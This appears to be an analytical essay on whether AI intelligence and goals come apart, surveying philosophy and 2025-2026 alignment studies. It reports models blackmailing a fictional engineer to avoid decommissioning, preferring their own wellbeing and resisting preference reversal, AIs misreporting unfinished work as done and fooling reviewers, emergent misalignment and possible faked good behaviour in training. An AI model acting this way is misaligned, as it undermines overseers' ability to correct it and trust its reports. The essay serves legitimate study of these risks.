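In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that an intelligence without values could hardly work. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the berry can poison it, so its sense of taste prevents a mistake that natural selection would otherwise weed out by killing the animal. Heylighen calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. More advanced ones let the animal see a thorn bush and avoid it without first feeling pain. Prediction and evaluation therefore developed together, and vision picks out dangers and opportunities while largely ignoring the rest.

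On this account, a mind needs values to pick out what is relevant, because there are too many possibilities to examine. A chess game of 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves at each, could go in 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, ways. The world outside the game has no such limit. A paperclip maximiser that tried to remove every possible obstacle would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and then how its remedies interfered with one another. Heylighen concludes that maximising one utility function in the real world is physically impossible.

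The numbers rule out an exhaustive search, but a dangerous machine wouldn't need one. Stockfish doesn't examine 10⁸⁸ games either. It drops most lines of play early by estimating how good each position is for winning, so a single goal is enough for it to pick out what is relevant. A paperclip maximiser could similarly learn what tends to matter for making paperclips and deal with only the likeliest obstacles. Heylighen could reply that chess is a closed world and that an open one calls for many different concerns, which keep one another in check. That is a reason to expect a general intelligence to have many values, but they needn't be kind, and Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness.

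His account of AI also makes it hard to extend the evolutionary argument to designed systems. He says that an AI does not have to keep itself alive, so it has only "acquired preferences" and no "inherent values", and that its goals come from its users. If so, its intelligence did not grow out of its own values, as an animal's did. A machine that applies the same skill to whatever goal a user types in seems more like an example of the orthogonality thesis than a refutation of it.

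Heylighen answers that language models learn from human writing, which teaches them what is true and what is acceptable at the same time. He therefore thinks a model planning a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. His claim is about one way of making AI, not about intelligence in general. An engineer who trained a system mainly on results, or retrained a language model for another purpose, might produce one that knows what is true but isn't guided by what is acceptable.

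### A portrait of economic reason

The paperclip maximiser reasons in a way that the German philosopher Max Horkheimer had already described, in 1941, as a condition of modern people. In his essay *End of Reason*, Horkheimer recalls that John Locke used the word "reason" for several things, including discovering truths, drawing conclusions, and the final cause, or purpose. Horkheimer thought that people still counted the others as rational but had dropped purpose. What remained was "the optimum adaptation of means to ends", which was as indispensable in war as in business.

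What Bostrom means by instrumental reason is almost exactly what Horkheimer (1947), in *Eclipse of Reason*, criticizes as "subjective reason". People who reason this way ask whether procedures suit purposes they more or less take for granted, and care little whether the purposes are reasonable. Under an older idea of "objective" reason, people were also supposed to judge the purposes.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argues that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". He discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a machine could solve problems no human could, yet never ask whether its course of action was a good idea. Then he decided that corporations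 are already machines like that. The people who run them can ask the question, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it. Chiang later told the interviewer Ezra Klein that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it (Notre Dame, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*).

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that calling the Pentagon's budget a black hole gives astronomers no reason to doubt that black holes exist. He argues that anyone who looks for resemblances between a theory and its supporters will find some. Hollywood celebrities talk a lot about global warming, but Hollywood's scandals aren't evidence about the climate. He adds that the worry about AI didn't start in Silicon Valley, since Bostrom was at Oxford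 and Yudkowsky, he thinks, was living in Chicago.

Alexander is right that explaining where an idea came from doesn't make it false, but it can remove one kind of support for the idea. Many people find it obvious that a superior mind would be better at finding means to its ends. If they find it obvious because their society talks about reason that way, their feeling is not evidence about minds. Readers of Plato might have found it equally obvious that a superior mind would have better ends. This criticism doesn't affect Armstrong's thought experiments or the calculations about gathering resources, which don't rely on anyone finding the conclusion obvious.

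Chiang also gives a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be relentless. He says the notion of superintelligence is so vague that we could imagine one with equal justification as a kindly genie or as a mathematician who spends all its time proving theorems. One reply is that even the mathematician would have the convergent goals. As one commenter on Slate Star Codex remarked, a powerful enough mathematician would turn your body into more of its own brain. Convergence has its usual exceptions here, but it gives a reason to expect relentlessness that doesn't depend on how billionaires behave.

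Corporations are modest evidence for Bostrom's view. Alexander points out that Facebook's employees know people value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on this knowledge. So an effective system can contain an understanding of human values without being guided by it. But a corporation is not a single mind, and Chiang blames its behaviour on what markets reward, not on how intelligence works.

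Another commenter connected the two complaints by arguing that the organisations most likely to build a runaway AI are companies whose first aim is money, which makes Chiang's worry about capitalism part of the worry about AI. If companies reward their machines only for results, as markets reward companies, they may build something like the machine in the portrait, even if many other kinds of superior mind are possible.

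## Do abilities and goals come apart in present AI systems?

Since Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, companies have trained many capable AI systems, so researchers can test how closely present training methods link goals to abilities. The results matter to anyone who wants to know what companies are likely to build and whether engineers can install the goals they choose. But the tests can't settle the thesis itself, which is about what is possible. Even if every capable system so far behaved kindly, somebody might still build one that didn't. A single badly behaved system shows only that bad behaviour is compatible with that system's abilities, and all the systems tested here fall well short of superintelligence.

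### Training for almost any score

Dung thinks that present AI research gives some support to the thesis. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and changes in ways that bring it more reward, as defined by a reward function that engineers write. Dung points out that a system can become excellent at scoring under almost any reward function, as long as the rewards aren't too rare to learn from. Even a large model capable of sophisticated processing can learn to maximise something as simple as points in a video game.

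Engineers' mistakes illustrate how a system can be very good at doing something pointless. Game-playing systems often find a trick that collects points without playing the game as the designers intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely.

Dung suggests that the reward function determines such a system's final goal, if attributing a goal just means describing a pattern in its behaviour. This is doubtful, because the game-playing agent mentioned earlier was rewarded for reaching a coin, but the pattern in its behaviour was running to the right. On Dung's own understanding of goals, running to the right was therefore its goal. The example still supports some separation between abilities and goals, because the agent's skill at getting around would have served either goal.

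The game examples are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they show only that one training method works for many goals, much as AIXI's formula does. A network that has learned one game usually can't do much else, so nobody can redirect its skill to a new goal, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about minds with broad abilities. Dung accepts that we don't know whether many different reward functions could produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex, real-world tasks. If only a few could, broad abilities would indirectly limit a system's goals. It is also unclear how far the argument extends beyond reinforcement learning, since some philosophers deny that a system trained purely on correct examples can have goals at all.

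### The same skills, different conduct

Language models are a better test because their abilities are broad. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then fine-tune it by training it further on much less material. If two models fine-tuned from the same base have the same abilities but behave differently, those abilities don't determine how a model behaves.

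Developers can change a model's behaviour without reducing its abilities. For *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude retrain other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of misconduct, such as violating people's privacy. Claude found changes that improved the scores for all ten without degrading the models' capabilities. Anthropic adds that measuring whether alignment research has succeeded is extremely hard, so better scores may not mean that the models' goals are better.

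Transcripts can show more than scores do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude models behave in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model is told to serve American interests, then reads emails revealing that a man called Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Models that blackmail Kyle often explain that being decommissioned would end their ability to serve American interests, so they have to prevent it. This is Bostrom's argument for self-preservation, applied to a goal the model had only just received.

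After training on ethical advice, a model in the same situation could still work out how to blackmail Kyle. It listed blackmail as its first option and saw that the affair would give it leverage over him, but it rejected blackmail as manipulative, considered four other options and decided to comply. Kutasov and colleagues could also make a model behave worse without any training, by instructing it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals.

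But a model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its choice. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this evidence may be getting less reliable, because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Kutasov and colleagues also have a less alarming explanation for the blackmail, which is that they think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and does what AIs do in such stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the model was at least partly imitating a character who reasons like Bostrom's superintelligence, and we can't infer that it had a final goal of its own.

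### Narrow training that spreads

In other experiments, training a model on one narrow task changed its conduct broadly. In the best known, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure computer code, and it became misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm and society, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts. The model could still refuse directly harmful requests, so the training hadn't simply removed its safeguards. Later researchers produced the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

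Researchers produced the effect with a very small change to the network, a single "rank-1 adapter", which adjusts a whole table of the network's numbers using one column and one row. A 4,000 by 4,000 table holds 16 million numbers, but the adapter has only 8,000 to set. Such a small change seems unlikely to rewrite much of what the model knows.

These experiments, usually taken as evidence of entanglement, show that training a model in one kind of bad conduct can lead to other kinds. The model could presumably write insecure code before the training, so it didn't gain a new ability that brought bad goals with it. Railton made a different claim, that engineers couldn't remove a machine's ethical sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. To support that, an experiment would have to show models becoming less capable as they became less ethical. If the misaligned models kept their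 skills, they are evidence that a model's conduct can change independently of its abilities.

The spread is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well it would score on particular questions afterwards. They also found that the training shifted this activity in similar ways on the training and test questions. What a model learns from bad examples therefore depends partly on associations it already has.

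Good conduct can spread too. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in dilemmas that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then compared several sets of training material, with sizes measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Training material | Size | Rate of misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None of the material below | – | 22% |
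| Similar dilemmas, with the AI resisting temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also reasoning about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is surprising because in the advice conversations a person faces the dilemma and the model only has to talk about it, whereas in the test the model itself has to act. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test scores but didn't reduce misconduct in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best. The reasons in the advice mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution" (Anthropic's statement of how it should behave), the rate was 19 per cent.

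Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, and this training cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they tested only a few scenarios and can't rule out others in which Claude would do harm.

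OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a different result. A model trained on documents about misaligned AIs behaved worse in situations that resembled the documents. These effects tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason, and they didn't extend to more realistic tests, where a model trained on documents about *aligned* AIs scored about the same. The two companies used different documents, models and tests, so both results may be correct. But Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

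Engineers can change a model's conduct a great deal with little training material and, it seems, little loss of ability. They can't yet predict how far a change will spread. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped that ability would bring good conduct, and for anyone who hoped to set a model's goals as freely as Bostrom's graph suggests.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

A model that stops blackmailing people may have a new goal, or it may only have learned to behave differently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models have anything like goals. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They then checked whether a utility function could account for each model's choices.

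Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the researchers gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then the share of a standard bell curve that lies below

(average utility of x − average utility of y) ÷ √(variance of x + variance of y)

If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the result is 1 and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

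This description fitted larger models better. Circular preferences appeared in less than 1 per cent of the groups of three outcomes sampled from the largest models. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would produce them in 25 per cent of groups, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. Larger models also valued some situations as means to better ones, in proportion to the probability that they would lead to them. This pattern vanished when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

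Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their preferences had been reversed, as goal-content integrity would lead us to expect. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that models actively resist changes, however. Larger models also tended to be more opposed to gaining power by coercion.

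The models' preferences also became more alike as they grew larger. This contradicts the strong claim that we can infer nothing about a system's goals from its intelligence, but not the orthogonality thesis itself. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because they learn from much the same text. If so, a company that trained a model on very different text might get one that was just as capable but had different preferences.

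Later researchers have questioned how consistent the preferences are. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes and wrote six variations on each, three better and three worse. One such "ladder" describes ten minutes of a person's happiness, ranging from faint contentment to the most intense joy of their life. As the happiness increases, a consistent model should never become less likely to choose it over a fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator. One model became less likely to choose it at two of the steps up.

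*Incoherent Values?* reports that only 59.5 per cent of the ladders rose without a dip across all the models, even though the models correctly identified the better outcome in pairs from the same ladder 97.3 per cent of the time. Larger models were not always more consistent. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 scored 58.6 per cent and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3 per cent. Reasoning improved consistency, raising the score of the smallest version, Nano, from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent.

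These figures conflict with the earlier ones less than they appear to, because each ladder has six steps and a single dip fails it. If every step had an independent 8 per cent chance of a dip, about 61 per cent of ladders would pass (0.92⁶), so occasional small reversals could explain the average. The results for GLM-4.5 may be the most telling. Its base version passed only 10.1 per cent of the time, and a version with further training passed up to 79.5 per cent. A base model already has most of its knowledge, so consistent preferences seem to come largely from the later training that gives it a character.

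### One mind or several?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) suggests that a model may seem inconsistent because it has several sets of preferences. In the study, seven models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might hit. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all cases, random noise around a single ranking couldn't explain the amount of inconsistency.

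Voting theory offers an explanation. Suppose a model has three consistent rankings and uses one of them at random each time it answers.

| Ranking in use | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | A | B | A |
| B, then C, then A | B | B | C |
| C, then A, then B | A | C | C |
| Chosen two times in three | A | B | C |

Each ranking is consistent, but the model as a whole prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts" and trace it to the millions of people whose writing and judgements go into a model. They found the equivalent of about 4.9 rankings behind one model's choices about the runaway car, 2.6 behind people's choices, and one behind Gemma 4 31B's. Gemma had about three when it judged jokes.

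But one model also seemed to have nearly five rankings of cities by population, which doesn't involve values. Some of the "members of parliament" may therefore just be different ways of guessing. Where the rankings do express values, the model has no final goal for a forecaster to find, even if the average of its answers looks stable.

Choices about time raise similar doubts. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued delayed money much as people do, but their main analysis excluded models without a consistent pattern. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models show an extreme and inconsistent bias towards the present when researchers test them with more than a standard questionnaire.

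### Preferring an outcome and working for it

Even a perfectly consistent ranking of outcomes isn't a goal unless it guides what the model does. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that it does. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models gave their highest-ranked answer more than 60 per cent of the time. But answering such a question is just another choice between outcomes, and doesn't require sustained effort to bring one about.

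Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested directly whether models put more effort into work that serves outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the choice experiment on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Panels of other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

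| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The prospect of their favourite outcomes made no detectable difference to how well the models wrote. They were able to write better, since they did so when implored to make an effort. They also didn't ignore consequences entirely, since they wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices aren't evidence of motives that carry over to other tasks.

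There are other possible explanations. A model might not believe that a sponsor exists, or it might care about an outcome and also have a strong habit of doing every task equally well. But the models in this experiment didn't behave like a paperclip maximiser, which would write the best essay it could if it thought there was even a small chance of a sponsor funding paperclips.

### A wrong goal, or no goal?

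If models don't reliably work towards the outcomes they rank highly, their failures may not serve a goal either. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent. They used the formula

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the target, and variance is how much the results scatter around that average. If an archer's arrows always land 3 centimetres left of the bullseye, the bias² is 9, the variance is 0 and all the error is consistent. If half land 3 centimetres to the left and half 3 centimetres to the right, the bias is 0, the variance is 9 and all the error is inconsistent. If half land 1 centimetre to the left and half 5 centimetres to the left, the bias² is 9 and the variance is 4, so about 31 per cent of the error is inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues call the inconsistent share "error-incoherence".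 A machine skilfully pursuing the wrong goal should make consistent errors, like the first archer.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks were better at both aiming for the right point and moving steadily towards it, but their aim improved faster with size.

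Hägele and colleagues expect that future AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their data don't fully support that forecast. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 5 to 0.2 and variance from 5 to 1.8, the incoherent share rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Most of the tasks also had a known right answer, and the model had no reason to give a wrong one. A model hiding a different goal would give the right answer too, so its goal wouldn't show up as an error.

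Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that they believe training didn't reward the wrong thing in any of their tasks. When training does reward the wrong thing, as with Dung's video-game system, they worry that consistent error will dominate as models become more capable, because a better model will pursue the wrong target more exactly.

There are signs that AIs' abilities and goals already diverge in ordinary work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that tend to play down problems in their own work and sometimes convince reviewers they have finished something when they haven't. In some cases, they fooled a reviewer who had been told to look for the kind of cheating that had occurred. Because these errors keep making the work look better than it is, they suggest a consistent bias rather than random mistakes. They may come from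 training that rewards work for looking finished, and they don't require the AI to have any plan beyond the task.

### Strange motives that might be safe enough

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AIs a mix of alien drives that happen to earn high rewards, and expect disaster once such an AI is powerful enough. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, takes the first prediction seriously but doubts that disaster must follow.

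In his view, alien motives are a serious problem if we build an AI that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can, and human-like motives with small flaws would be a problem too. But we don't have to build such an AI. He thinks we should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, which depends mostly on whether they reject opportunities to go rogue. An AI could refuse to blackmail Kyle because it objects to blackmail, even if it doesn't want the same future we do. Its objection doesn't have to rest on human concepts, as long as it holds in every dangerous situation the AI actually meets.

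Carlsmith compares this with image recognition, where programs make strange mistakes but are often reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. He thinks that if the good behaviour of today's AIs already comes from a mix of strange drives, more powerful AIs could behave at least as well for similarly strange reasons. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make the next generation safe.

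Häggström's paperclip maximiser judged every plan by its result, so nothing stopped it from taking what it needed. An AI that objects to certain actions might reject a plan however good the result. The model that listed blackmail and then rejected it at least talked like such an AI. But Carlsmith admits that an AI with some long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its objections don't quite cover. It might also fake good behaviour during training. Strange motives also make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, where its objections would have to hold the first time they are really needed. The experiments on training give mixed evidence about whether they would, since ethical advice carried over to very different situations but other lessons didn't. Carlsmith still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to stop AIs smarter than people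 from seeking power, and he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm that anyone might need to try.
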